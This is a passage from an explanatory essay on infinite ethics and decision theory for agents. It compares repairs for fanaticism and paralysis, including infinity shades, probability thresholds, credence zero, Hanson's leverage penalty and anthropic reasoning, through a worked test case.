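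In the test case, the canonically infinite world has no effect on the scores because it contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, so A and B score 0. If they were the only options, the agent would go on to step 2 and choose A, which is worth 1,000 units in a finite world. But C scores 0.9 × 10⁻¹², so the agent chooses it at step 1 and destroys 1,000 units without comparing finite values.

The rule extends Schlesinger's proposal to choose the act with the highest chance of an infinite reward. Because it also subtracts the chance of an infinite evil, it can handle gambles that leave the ordinary sum undefined. If C carried a 10⁻²⁰ chance of infinite evil, its score would hardly change.

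Giving infinite stakes priority ends the paralysis but makes the agent fanatical. The agent would have to destroy a million human species even for a much smaller chance of infinite good than C offers. Bostrom adds that infinity makes an existing problem worse. When someone proposes a great sacrifice for a vast but finite good, we can often answer that the chance of success is too small. If the good is infinite, that answer works only if the chance is below every positive real number.

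### Whether far-fetched possibilities cancel out

Defenders of the rule might say that it would rarely lead to such acts in practice. For every story in which a terrible act causes an infinite good, we can invent an opposite one in which it causes an infinite evil. If we have no evidence for either story, the two seem equally probable. Every act would then score 0, and the agent could choose on ordinary grounds.

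Bostrom replies that the probabilities would have to match exactly. An agent's credences in such stories depend on how simple the hypotheses seem, loose analogies, the statements of authorities, and hunches. It would be almost miraculous if these influences always balanced. A near balance may even be worse than a clear imbalance, because a slight hunch could then commit the agent to an enormous sacrifice.

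Small imbalances can also reverse the ranking of A and B. If the agent thinks an infinite good is more likely to result from doing nothing than from helping, even by 10⁻³⁰, it must do nothing. In a computer, rounding errors could have the same effect. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits, so two scores that should be equal can differ slightly if the program adds the probabilities for each in a different order.

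### Whether infinite stakes favour ordinary decency

Another defence is that infinite stakes favour some acts over others, but mostly the acts that common morality already recommends. Bostrom calls this kind of premise an *empirical stabilizing assumption*, because it holds only if the world is a certain way.

In one of Bostrom's examples, by far the most likely source of infinite value is a God who will give all of humanity eternal life if we collectively behave well enough, and will otherwise end the world. Under the rule, we should then follow traditional morality and encourage others to do the same.

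The other example is that our descendants might discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite universe. We would then have reason to make it more likely that they survive, gain this power and use it well. Ending world hunger seems more likely to help than to hinder this, and genocide seems more likely to hinder it. The rule applies even if the probability of success is tiny, because it depends only on which acts make success more likely.

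The table shows how the agent's choice in the test case depends on what it believes about infinite stakes.

| The agent's beliefs | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only C might bring about an infinite good | 0 | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | C |
| C is equally likely to bring about an infinite evil | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| The same, but B has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of the good | 0 | 9 × 10⁻³¹ | 0 | B |
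| Only A and C might bring about the good, A with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | A |
| The same, but A's chance is 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | C |

Bostrom thinks the practical effects of the rule may not be very radical. It would make learning about infinite possibilities enormously valuable, but not everyone would have to take up cosmology or theology. Building a fairer, richer and better-educated society might be an efficient way to ensure that such knowledge eventually guides public policy.

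Still, it isn't clear that any suitable assumption is true. The examples also concern people, whose best way of influencing the far future may well be to behave decently. A much more powerful agent might find more direct ways to raise the chance of an infinite good, and the rule would require it to use them no matter how much finite value was lost.

Even where the rule gives the right answer, its reason may seem wrong. Under the rule, genocide would ultimately be wrong because it lowers the score in step 1. Bostrom's partial defence is that the more immediate reasons against genocide remain familiar: it inflicts great harm, leads to war and destroys opportunities for cooperation. Only the explanation of why these consequences matter would be unusual, and most people have never heard of the systematic theories behind ordinary morality either.

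### Infinity shades

The opposite policy is to ignore every possibility that involves infinite value, however probable it is. Bostrom calls this rule *infinity shades*. The agent calculates expected values as usual but leaves out all worlds that contain infinite value. It still believes that such worlds are possible, unlike an agent that gives them zero credence, but the belief has no effect on its choices. In the test case,

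EV(A) = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

EV(B) = 0.9 × 0 = 0

EV(C) ≈ 0.9 × (−1,000) = −900

so the agent ranks the acts in the order A, B, C. A defender could add that our moral intuitions formed in situations without infinite values, so a rule that leaves out such values should match those intuitions fairly well.

The match fails when an act is likely to produce infinite value. Suppose an act gives up one unit of value for a 0.99 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. The agent counts only the 0.01 chance of failure, in which it loses the unit for nothing, so it refuses.

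The rule also distorts more ordinary decisions, such as the choice between two groups of physicists in Bostrom's research council example. Suppose the council gives a credence of 0.5 each to the Oxford Group's theory, on which the world is infinite, and the Cambridge Group's, on which it is finite. Funding the Cambridge Group would do 100 units of good if its theory is true and 10 if it is false. The Oxford proposal is slightly stronger, so the figures are 110 and 11. Counting both possibilities, the council gets

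Oxford: 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 11 = 60.5

Cambridge: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55

and funds Oxford. With infinity shades, it considers only the finite world, where the Oxford theory is false. Oxford is then worth 5.5 and Cambridge 50, so Cambridge gets the money. The council would make the same choice if it were 99 percent sure that the world was infinite. For the same reason, an agent with infinity shades would accept a bet that wins one unit if the world is finite and loses a million if it is infinite.

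A narrower version of the rule ignores only the infinite values that the agent might cause. It adds infinity shades to the causal approach, and Bostrom finds this the only potentially useful combination of repairs for anyone who thinks the arrangement of value in space and time doesn't matter. Under this rule, A's 1,000 units count in full in both worlds and only C's prize is ignored. The Oxford Group would also get its grant.

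The narrower rule still makes the agent refuse a 0.99 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Like the causal approach, it requires the agent to do good even when this doesn't raise the total value of the world. Neither version of the rule helps with the St Petersburg and Pasadena games, in which every payoff is finite.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could ignore C's prize because it is so unlikely, rather than because it is infinite. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who described the St Petersburg gamble, proposed counting very small probabilities as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) discusses several thresholds that later writers suggested. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar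 grounds. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person.

Suppose the agent in the test case ignores every probability below 10⁻⁹. This removes the fanaticism, because C's one-in-a-trillion chance disappears, leaving only the 1,000 units of damage. But the paralysis remains, because the agent still has a credence of 0.1 that the world is canonically infinite, so all three expected values still contain the undefined term 0.1 × (∞ − ∞).

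A threshold above 0.1 would remove the infinite world too, but the agent would then ignore most serious risks. Bostrom similarly argues that a threshold low enough for us to take the risk of a reactor meltdown seriously is also low enough to include an infinite world, which we should consider more probable than a meltdown at any particular reactor. The agent therefore needs a separate repair for the paralysis, such as counting only the difference each act makes. With both repairs, A is worth 1,000, B is worth 0 and C is worth −1,000.

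Whether a threshold prevents fanaticism depends on where it lies. C's chance is 2,000 times Monton's threshold, so the threshold would not exclude it. Even with a threshold of one in a billion, the agent would sacrifice any finite value for a two-in-a-billion chance of an infinite good. If C's chance rose from just below that threshold to just above it, the agent would go from ignoring the prize to valuing it above everything else. Kosonen shows that such an agent would give up a fixed amount of value for an arbitrarily small increase in probability, as long as the increase crossed the threshold.

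We could soften the threshold by reducing probabilities just above it without setting them to zero. This makes the jump smaller for finite prizes, but an infinite prize multiplied by any positive weight is still infinite. Another suggestion is to make the threshold vague, which would at least avoid an arbitrary exact number.

### Which possibilities count as small

How small a probability is depends on how finely we describe the possibilities. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and a huge number N. The game is clearly worth playing. But every result is extremely improbable, so an agent that ignores improbable results has nothing left to consider. It could ignore results only until their combined probability reaches the threshold, but this rule doesn't determine which ones to ignore. The game looks better if the agent starts with the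 lowest payoffs and worse if it starts with the highest.

Act A has the same problem. There may be billions of ways for its 1,000 units to reach different people, each with a probability below 10⁻⁹. Kosonen considers the natural solution of treating equally good results as the same. This works for A but not for Pruss's game, where every result has a different value. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes first combining neighbouring results into groups that are each probable enough to pass the threshold. The agent would still need a rule for how large to make the groups.

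Ignoring improbable results can also violate dominance. In the simplest case, an agent values a ticket with a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning a million dollars no more than having no ticket, although the ticket can't turn out worse and might turn out better. The agent could use the ignored results to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this fails in more complicated cases.

A version called *tail discounting* avoids these problems. The agent ranks an act's possible results from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. In Pruss's game, the agent ignores the lowest and highest payoffs and values the game at about N/2. In the test case, the agent ignores C's prize.

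Small chances can also add up across agents. Kosonen describes an asteroid that 100,000 defence systems could try to stop, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If they all try, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 percent. But if each operator uses Buffon's threshold, they all ignore their own chance of success and do nothing. They could avoid this by considering what the whole group can achieve. The right choice for each agent would then depend on the choices facing other agents, even distant ones that it can't influence.

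### Losing money through a series of trades

Kosonen thinks exploitation may be the most serious challenge to every version of the proposal. Suppose an agent cares only about money, values each dollar equally and ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000. It has a ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. If the ticket wins, a trader will offer to exchange the $1,000 for a 2 percent chance of $1 million. The agent would accept, because the 2 percent chance is above its threshold and has an expected value of $20,000.

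Before the draw, however, the agent has only a 0.02 percent chance of winning the ticket's prize and then the million. This is below its threshold, so it considers the ticket worthless if the exchange goes ahead. Without the exchange, the ticket is worth $10. The agent will therefore pay the trader $5 to withdraw the offer, although it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing the exchange later. Philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*.

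One reply is that the agent should decide in advance to refuse the exchange and stick to that plan. Kosonen answers with a version that involves losses. Suppose the ticket instead has a 1 percent chance of leaving the agent with a dangerous gamble, which has a 2 percent risk of losing $1 million and otherwise pays a few cents. If that happens, the trader will let the agent give up the gamble for free. An agent that avoids exploitation by sticking to its plan would have to keep the gamble, which seems unreasonable. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects both foresight and sticking to a plan as general defences against exploitation.

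A better reply is that fanatical agents can be exploited too. Kosonen shows that someone who values a St Petersburg ticket above every finite amount may pay to avoid a later exchange they could simply refuse, much as Lin wasted $50 on her journey. Since money pumps are a reason to doubt both approaches, they don't show that we should prefer fanaticism to a threshold.

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* raises a further objection to ignoring small probabilities, a practice named after Nicolaus Bernoulli. Anyone who does this needs a procedure for deciding which probabilities are safe to ignore. The paper argues that any such procedure leads either to fanatical choices as bad as those of standard decision theory or to circular preferences.

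Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends treating tiny probabilities as zero by appealing to uncertainty about which model is correct. Suppose you think a roulette wheel is equally likely to be fair or to land on black every time. A fair wheel has a 0.4737 probability of landing on red, so your credence in red is half of that, or 0.2368. When a model gives a probability as small as one in a trillion, we usually think the model is far more likely than that to be wrong, which is a good reason not to trust the exact figure. But if any model we take seriously gives the prize some chance, the average over all models is still above zero, and we need a further argument for treating it as zero.

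### The case for accepting some fanaticism

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, asks how much we should be willing to sacrifice for a tiny probability of an astronomically large gain. The fanatical view is that we should make any finite sacrifice if the gain is large enough. Several philosophers argue that we should accept this for finite gains, and an infinite gain would be better still.

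Wilkinson is one of them. According to a *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, our intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, because people often ignore probabilities or misjudge them badly. The main argument, which Kosonen sets out in a more formal version, compares a safe act worth 1,000 units with a risky act that has a tiny chance of an enormous payoff:

- We don't know how much value there was in distant times and places, such as ancient Egypt. As in the Methuselah example, enough uncertainty of the right kind makes the risky act better by stochastic dominance.
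- If so, there must be some amount of value in ancient Egypt for which we would still prefer the risky act if we knew that amount. Otherwise, we would prefer the risky act now while knowing that we would stop preferring it whatever we learned.
- A known amount of value in ancient Egypt should not affect which act is better today. The risky act is therefore better even without the uncertainty.

To reject the conclusion, we have to reject one of these steps. For example, we could say that the right choice between two charities may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

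However, a fanatical agent can't consistently accept the first two steps either, an objection Kosonen credits to Russell. By stochastic dominance, an improved St Petersburg game that always creates one more happy life than the original is better. But however many lives the improved game turned out to create, a fanatical agent would prefer an unplayed ticket for the original, just as Lin preferred her own ticket. By the reasoning in the second step, the improved game is not better. Kosonen concludes that the argument can't be sound.

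In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk argues from weaker assumptions, using a rescue case. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You can be certain of saving the one person on the small island, or you can head for the large island, which has four people, with a one-in-three chance of reaching it.

Suppose first that you don't know who is where, and that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If you go to the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. If you head for the large island, each has a chance of 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15. Heading for the large island seems clearly better, since it improves everyone's chance.

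Now suppose you do know who is where. You can still save one person for certain or four people with a chance of one in three. If it doesn't matter which people you save, heading for the large island is still better. (This step also assumes that two acts are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every possible case, and that "at least as good as" is transitive.)

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the small island has *n* people, the large one has *m*, and you reach the large one with probability *p*, you should head for the large one whenever *p* × *m* is greater than *n*. At the test case's one-in-a-trillion odds, you should abandon 1,000 people for a chance to save more than 10¹⁵.

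This argument is awkward for people who ignore small probabilities. Each person compares only two chances of staying alive, without having to weigh a larger benefit against a smaller chance of getting it. It is hard to see why anyone would prefer the lower chance, even if both are tiny. But if we apply a threshold to the whole rescue, we must choose the small island, which lowers everyone's chance of survival.

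Kowalczyk also explains why we may reasonably hesitate in practice. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25. But if the expert's estimate could be wrong by just 1 in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the true figure could be anything from 0.25 to 2.25, so we can't be confident that the donation is better than saving one life for certain. This justifies caution about vast finite payoffs, but it doesn't help with infinite ones, where the exact probability makes no difference.

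The rescue argument has its own trouble with infinity. Imagine an endless row of people in danger. The first plan has a 1/3 chance of saving only the first person, a 2/9 chance of saving the first two, a 4/27 chance of saving the first four, and so on. The second has a 1/3 chance of saving only the second person, a 2/9 chance of saving only the third and fourth, a 4/27 chance of saving only the fifth through eighth, and so on. The first plan seems better, because under it the first person is sure to survive instead of sure to die, and everyone else is twice as likely to survive. But both plans save the same numbers of people with the same probabilities, so if it doesn't matter who survives, they are equally good.

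The principles behind the rescue argument are therefore inconsistent when infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk suggests that our idea of "better" is not precise enough to determine which principle we should restrict, and that fanaticism about rescues is true whichever one we choose. This preserves the conclusion for finite populations. But an agent that gives any credence to an infinite world must always allow for infinitely many possible people, so it would always have to rely on the restricted principles.

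More recently, *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) argues that we should act as fanaticism recommends when we are unsure which view of risk is correct. If an agent weights each view by its credence in it, infinite stakes under the fanatical view outweigh all finite stakes under the others. But someone who rejects fanaticism can also reject this weighting, since it applies expected-value reasoning to a small chance that fanaticism is true.

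Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, takes a position between the two sides. Firmly rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles: preferences should not run in circles, a minimal version of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. But getting from these principles to even a weak form of fanaticism requires much more controversial premises. Tarsney suggests that people who find fanaticism implausible should leave some preferences incomplete. In the test case, an agent could then prefer A to B without having to rank A against C, and could permissibly choose either A or C.

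## Changing the agent's credences

Each infinite term in the test case is a credence multiplied by a value. Most of the repairs so far change the value or the rule for using it. Even infinity shades, which drop infinite worlds from the choice, leave the agent's credence in those worlds unchanged. A designer could instead change the credence so that the infinite term disappears from the sum or becomes harmless.

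### Credence zero

In the simplest version, the agent gives zero credence to every hypothesis in which infinite value exists or could arise. It then gives the finite world a credence of 1 and C's gamble no chance of success, so A is worth 1,000, B is worth 0 and C is worth −1,000.

The drawback is that the agent can never change its mind. Under Bayes' rule, its credence in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

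P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior probability of zero whatever the evidence. Three independent observations, each a million times as likely in an infinite universe as in a finite one, would raise an agent's credence in the infinite universe from one in a trillion to 99.9999 percent, but would leave a credence of zero unchanged.

This may not matter much if the agent only needs to act well. Anything it observes in a finite time would also fit a large enough finite universe. Evidence for an infinite universe would therefore move its credence towards larger finite ones, and it would predict the results of vaccine trials and famines as well as anyone. It goes wrong when something depends on whether the universe is infinite or just very large, as in the bets and research grants that mislead an agent with infinity shades.

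Even if the agent rules out infinite universes, its credences in very large finite ones can cause a less obvious problem. Finite universes have no largest possible size, so C's prize could still exceed the 2 × 10¹⁵ units it needs to overtake A, and the sum over all possible sizes could diverge, as it does in the St Petersburg gamble. Ruling out infinity is enough only if the agent's credences also fall fast enough as size increases, or are zero above some maximum size.

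### The case that the stakes are finite

A credence of zero would be easier to defend if physics ruled out infinite stakes. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that it does, unless our understanding of physics is wrong in quite specific ways. Their claim is only about the value our decisions can affect, so the universe could still be infinite.

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing we send out can ever reach places more than about 14.5 billion light-years away, although we can see much farther. Our influence is also limited in time. Ordinary matter will probably decay and black holes will evaporate, leaving isolated particles that our present acts no longer affect. Dyson's plan to think forever by thinking ever more slowly also fails, because accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation that keeps the temperature above a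 fixed minimum. A finite region can hold only a finite amount of information. By one standard limit, the reachable universe can hold at most about 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits.

Finitely many bits allow only finitely many states of the world, so the best state is a finite number of steps above the worst. Sandberg and Manheim apply this even to people who consider one good infinitely better than another. The mass of the Milky Way would make at most about 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries. Someone who would give up any number of blueberries for one banana can therefore value a blueberry at 1 and a banana at 3 × 10⁴⁵ + 1, and will make the same choices. (If there can be at most M of each good, the paper gives a third, still better good a value of M² + 1. This is slightly too low, but (M + 1)² works.)

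These finite values reproduce the person's choices only between certain outcomes. If the chance of the banana is small enough, the blueberries have the higher expected value. Sandberg and Manheim therefore also argue for a smallest meaningful probability. They imagine Robert, who has a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that he will receive $100 billion. Bank statements, newspapers and friends might together provide evidence of 10⁵⁰ to 1 that he had received it, but he would still be almost certain that he had not. They think it would be absurd to choose a prize that he could never believe he had won. They suggest a limit based on the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, which gives a smallest probability of about 1 in e^(10¹²³). This limit is far too low to exclude C's chance of one in a trillion.

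Hibbard would restrict the definitions of AI systems to finite sets, and considers these adequate because our universe is finite. Such an agent has no hypothesis on which anything infinite happens, which amounts to giving infinity zero credence. The restriction also deals with the problem of ever larger finite worlds, because every expected value is finite if there are finitely many possible outcomes and each has a finite value. De Blanc's theorems do not apply, because they require infinitely many hypotheses. The designer still has to decide how large the sets should be, and the decision affects what the agent does.

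Even with finite stakes, the agent may choose C over A. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the Milky Way has the mass of about 4 × 10⁴⁰ human bodies. If C's prize were one happy year for that many people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would be worth 4 × 10²⁸ units, far more than A.

The main reply is that the physics could be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim accept that this deserves some very small credence, and that any chance of error makes the expected value infinite again. They offer two reasons not to worry. The first is that revisions of physics have tended to tighten limits instead of removing them, as relativity did when it ruled out motions that Newton's theory allowed. The second is that the usual arguments for risk neutrality don't apply. Someone who prefers $100 for certain to a 60 percent chance of $200 might take the gamble if they expected many similar offers, since the losses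 would average out, but there is only one set of physical laws to bet on. The first reason supports a low credence but not a credence of zero, and the second changes the decision rule.

In *the upper limit of value*, an online discussion of Sandberg and Manheim's paper, one reader puts the chance that we are wrong about physics being finite above 0.1 percent. That is much too high to dismiss as we might dismiss Pascal's mugger. Another reader thinks we probably face infinite stakes already, under decision theories that link our choices to those of our copies.

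The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made both points in an exchange with Manheim, though he agreed that the speed of light and entropy probably keep our causal influence finite. Carlsmith added that ethical theories usually aim to cover physically impossible cases too, and that we have clear intuitions about some infinite cases, such as that heaven is better than hell. Manheim doubted that our intuitions about such implausible cases tell us much. He also argued that people with limited time should require more than a nonzero possibility before they consider a theory. This is sensible advice about what to pay attention to, but it gives an expected-value agent no reason to lower its credence to zero.

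Limiting the agent's credences to established physics may not rule out infinite value. Sandberg and Manheim set aside Boltzmann brains because our acts have no predictable effect on them, but they make an exception for an act that destroyed space-time itself, for example by triggering the decay of an unstable vacuum. If Boltzmann brains matter, such an act would affect infinitely many of them.

### Infinitely small credences

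Hyperreal numbers allow a compromise between zero and an ordinary credence. Suppose the agent gives C's gamble an infinitesimal chance of success, 1/ω, instead of one in a trillion. The prize then adds the following to C's expected value:

If the prize is worth ω: 1/ω × ω = 1

If the prize is worth 500ω: 1/ω × 500ω = 500

If the prize is worth ω²: 1/ω × ω² = ω

In the first two cases, C is worth about −999 and −500, so A is better. In the third, C is infinitely better than A. A credence of 1/ω offsets payoffs up to about the size of ω but not larger ones, and there is always a larger one. To offset them all, the agent's credence would have to fall as the payoff grew.

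The method also needs a hyperreal value to multiply. The extended real numbers have no rule for multiplying 1/ω by ∞. If the value of a canonically infinite world is undefined, multiplying it by an infinitely small credence leaves it undefined.

An observation that is a million times as likely if C's gamble will succeed raises such an agent's credence in success from 1/ω to about 1,000,000/ω, which is still infinitely small. No finite amount of evidence could convince the agent that the gamble will succeed. But the observation also raises the expected value of a prize worth ω from 1 to about a million, so the agent acts on the possibility of success while still practically certain that the gamble will fail.

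Sandberg and Manheim reject infinitely small probabilities, arguing that a physical system can represent only finitely many numbers and so has a smallest positive one. This isn't convincing, since a short program could store 1/ω as a symbol and calculate with it. An infinitely small credence is harder to justify than to represent. Cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously, and an agent that gave it a credence of 1/ω would be almost as closed to the evidence as one that gave it zero. An infinitely small credence is more plausible for the claim that one particular agent can bring about an infinite good.

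### A penalty on claims of large influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a general reason to doubt such claims. If the fate of N people depends on one person's choice, only about one person in N can be in that position. So before looking at any evidence, an agent's credence that it can decide the fate of N people should be at most about 1/N. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who introduced the term "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, calls this a *leverage penalty* in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and develops it into a proposal for an AI's prior.

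Suppose a mugger asks for a wallet worth 5 units and promises one unit of welfare to each of N people. Without the penalty, the agent would give the promise a credence of one in a million. With it, the credence is 10⁻⁶/N, and the offer is worth

10⁻⁶/N × N = 10⁻⁶ units

however large N is. The mugger gains nothing by promising more. The penalty works the same way in the test case. If C's prize is one unit for each of N people, its chance falls from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹²/N, so the prize adds only 10⁻¹² units and C comes last.

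The penalty needs help from the universal prior's weight of about 2⁻ᵏ for a hypothesis of *k* bits. Without that weight, the agent might give a chance of 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on. Each possibility would add one expected life and the sum would be infinite. With both penalties, a hypothesis that takes *k* bits and lets the agent affect N people adds

2⁻ᵏ × 1/N × N = 2⁻ᵏ

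and these terms have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorem does not rule this out. It assumes a computable lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis, and no such bound exists when the probability shrinks with N, because the largest values of N grow faster than any computable function.

An agent with this prior can still be persuaded, for odd reasons, to pay. An offer has the same expected value whether it promises N units or N/500, so a mugger does better by making many small offers than one large one. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* claims that a penalty exactly proportional to the reward prevents this kind of inconsistency. That seems mistaken if the penalty applies to each offer separately, because the agent would then value 2,000 offers at a penny each 2,000 times as much as one offer at $20.

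### The muggle

Yudkowsky mainly worries that a severe penalty can make an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. In his essay, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) for five dollars. The agent gives the promise a credence of one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, but the agent still doesn't believe the promise, because that would take about a googol (10¹⁰⁰) bits of evidence, more than human senses could deliver.

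Later a colleague at a physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying civilisation, so the equations, if true, would give them enormous influence. The agent therefore concludes that the equations must be false. Sandberg and Manheim argue that Robert's tiny probability should be disregarded because he could never be convinced, whereas in Yudkowsky's story the agent's inability to be convinced counts against its prior.

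How serious this is depends on how steep the penalty is. Suppose the mugger promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives and provides evidence that is a billion times as likely if the promise is true:

| Penalty | Credence before the evidence | Credence after | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹¹ | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1/N² | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹¹ | 10⁻⁹¹ |

Under the steeper penalty, the agent neither believes the mugger nor acts on the evidence. Under Hanson's penalty, it still thinks the mugger is lying but pays anyway, because the expected benefit of paying rises in proportion to the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky finds this less foolish than ignoring the torn sky, but he is uneasy about an agent that pays for a promise it considers almost certainly false.

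Hanson's penalty causes no such trouble when the stakes are the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we can reach could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that their fate depends on the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived. The prior probability of being one of those people is then around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain around a million bits a second. If only people on Earth have experiences like ours, looking around a room provides enough evidence. Ordinary observation likewise raises the tiny initial credence that we can do anything about global warming, which will affect billions or trillions of future people. This answers the objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that the penalty makes such influence absurdly unlikely.

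Yudkowsky would add a rule that an agent that gets strong evidence for something it had considered all but impossible should question its prior as well as the evidence, and not just apply Bayes' rule. A person who saw the sky open would probably conclude that their original estimate had been wrong. Yudkowsky admits that the rule isn't fully specified and describes the whole problem as wide open.

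A penalty based on the number of people affected wouldn't apply if a mugger threatened a single victim with an immense number of years of pain. Counting moments of life instead of people might close this gap. The penalty also seems to let bystanders, who have no influence over the outcome, believe the mugger when the person being mugged must not, even though they have the same evidence. To prevent this, the penalty has to apply to anyone's belief that a particular person has such influence. A more basic objection is that credences should describe the world, so we shouldn't adjust them to fix a problem with an expected-value sum. Hanson's argument is a partial answer, since it supports the penalty without relying on expected value.

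That reason depends on the number of people being finite. Suppose there are infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Person 1 could decide the fate of everyone with an odd number, person 2 the fate of persons 2, 6, 10 and so on (twice the odd numbers), person 3 the fate of persons 4, 12, 20 and so on (four times the odd numbers), and so on for everyone else. Each person would then decide the fate of infinitely many people, with no overlap, so great influence would not be rare. *Pascal's Muggle* restricts the argument to finite networks of causes, and suggests that if problems arise only with infinity, the fault may lie with infinity.

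The leverage penalty also doesn't lower the agent's credence in worlds that are infinite whatever the agent does. In the canonically infinite world that Bostrom describes, the infinite joys and sorrows already exist, and the agent does not claim to have caused them. Act A changes only 1,000 units there, which is too little influence to trigger the penalty, so the agent's credence in that world stays at 0.1. The expected values of A, B and C are therefore still undefined. The penalty addresses fanaticism, but the agent needs a different remedy for paralysis.

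### Counting observers

Hanson's argument relies on how likely an agent is to occupy a particular position among all the people who exist. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *self-locating* or *anthropic*, and infinities cause problems for it too.

Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many copies of a person are created in identical rooms, one for heads and two for tails. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes two popular ways for someone who wakes up in one of these rooms to assign a credence to heads. Under the *self-indication assumption*, observers reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist. There is one possible observer under heads and two under tails, so the credence in heads is ⅓. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers keep the ordinary probability of each world and reason as if they were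 randomly chosen from the observers within it, so the credence in heads is ½.

The self-indication assumption multiplies each world's probability by its number of observers and divides by the expected number of observers:

P(world | I exist) = P(world) × observers in world / expected number of observers

The self-indication assumption therefore favours larger worlds. In an example from Bostrom, physicists are about to test whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A presumptuous philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary because the larger universe is a trillion trillion times as likely.

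The formula fails if the expected number of observers is infinite. The agent in the test case has a credence of 0.1 in an infinite world, so the finite world's share is a finite number divided by ∞, which is zero. The agent becomes certain from its own existence alone that the world is infinite, and several repairs that rely on the finite case to rank A above B no longer work. If two theories both describe infinite worlds, the formula gives ∞/∞ for each and cannot divide the agent's credence between them.

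Weighting each world's probability by its number of observers can fail even when every world is finite. Suppose that, for each positive integer n, a world with 2ⁿ observers has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of observers is then 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Dividing the weighted probabilities by this total gives every world a probability of zero, so the probabilities no longer add up to 1.

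The self-sampling assumption fails at a later step. It can keep the credence of 0.1 in the infinite world, but it cannot then give infinitely many observers an equal chance of being the agent, because the chances would add up to infinity if each were above zero and to zero otherwise.

### Deciding without counting

Armstrong avoids these credences. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* uses the ordinary probabilities an outsider would assign to the worlds, and never asks which observer it is. It considers how its decision is linked to the decisions of others, and accepts a link if believing in it makes it true. For example, if two identical copies both believe they will decide alike, they will do so. The agent then picks the decision with the best expected result, given those links.

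In the coin example, suppose each copy can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If the agent cares about the total gained by all copies, buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2 × (1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so it should buy at any price below £⅔. If it cares about the average, buying is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and it should buy only below £½. These are the prices that the two assumptions would recommend, but the difference now comes from the agent's goal and not from its beliefs. The presumptuous philosopher also looks less odd. If he cares about the total, he accepts long odds because a trillion trillion copies would win the same bet.

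Armstrong says that the theory works with infinitely many observers as it does with finitely many, provided utilities are bounded or the agent has finitely many options. For an aggregative goal, finitely many options aren't enough, since the test case has only three acts and their expected values are still undefined. Bounded utility would solve this, but it would have the drawbacks of any bound. Armstrong also leaves open how differing agents should divide the gains from their links, which would require a theory of negotiation.

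### Weighting observers by how hard they are to locate

We could keep credences about our own position by dropping the assumption that all observers are equally likely. A proposal called UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption") does this by extending the universal prior, also called the universal distribution, from worlds to observers. To specify an observer, a program has to describe the world and then pick out the observer within it. If this takes *k* bits in total, the observer gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ.

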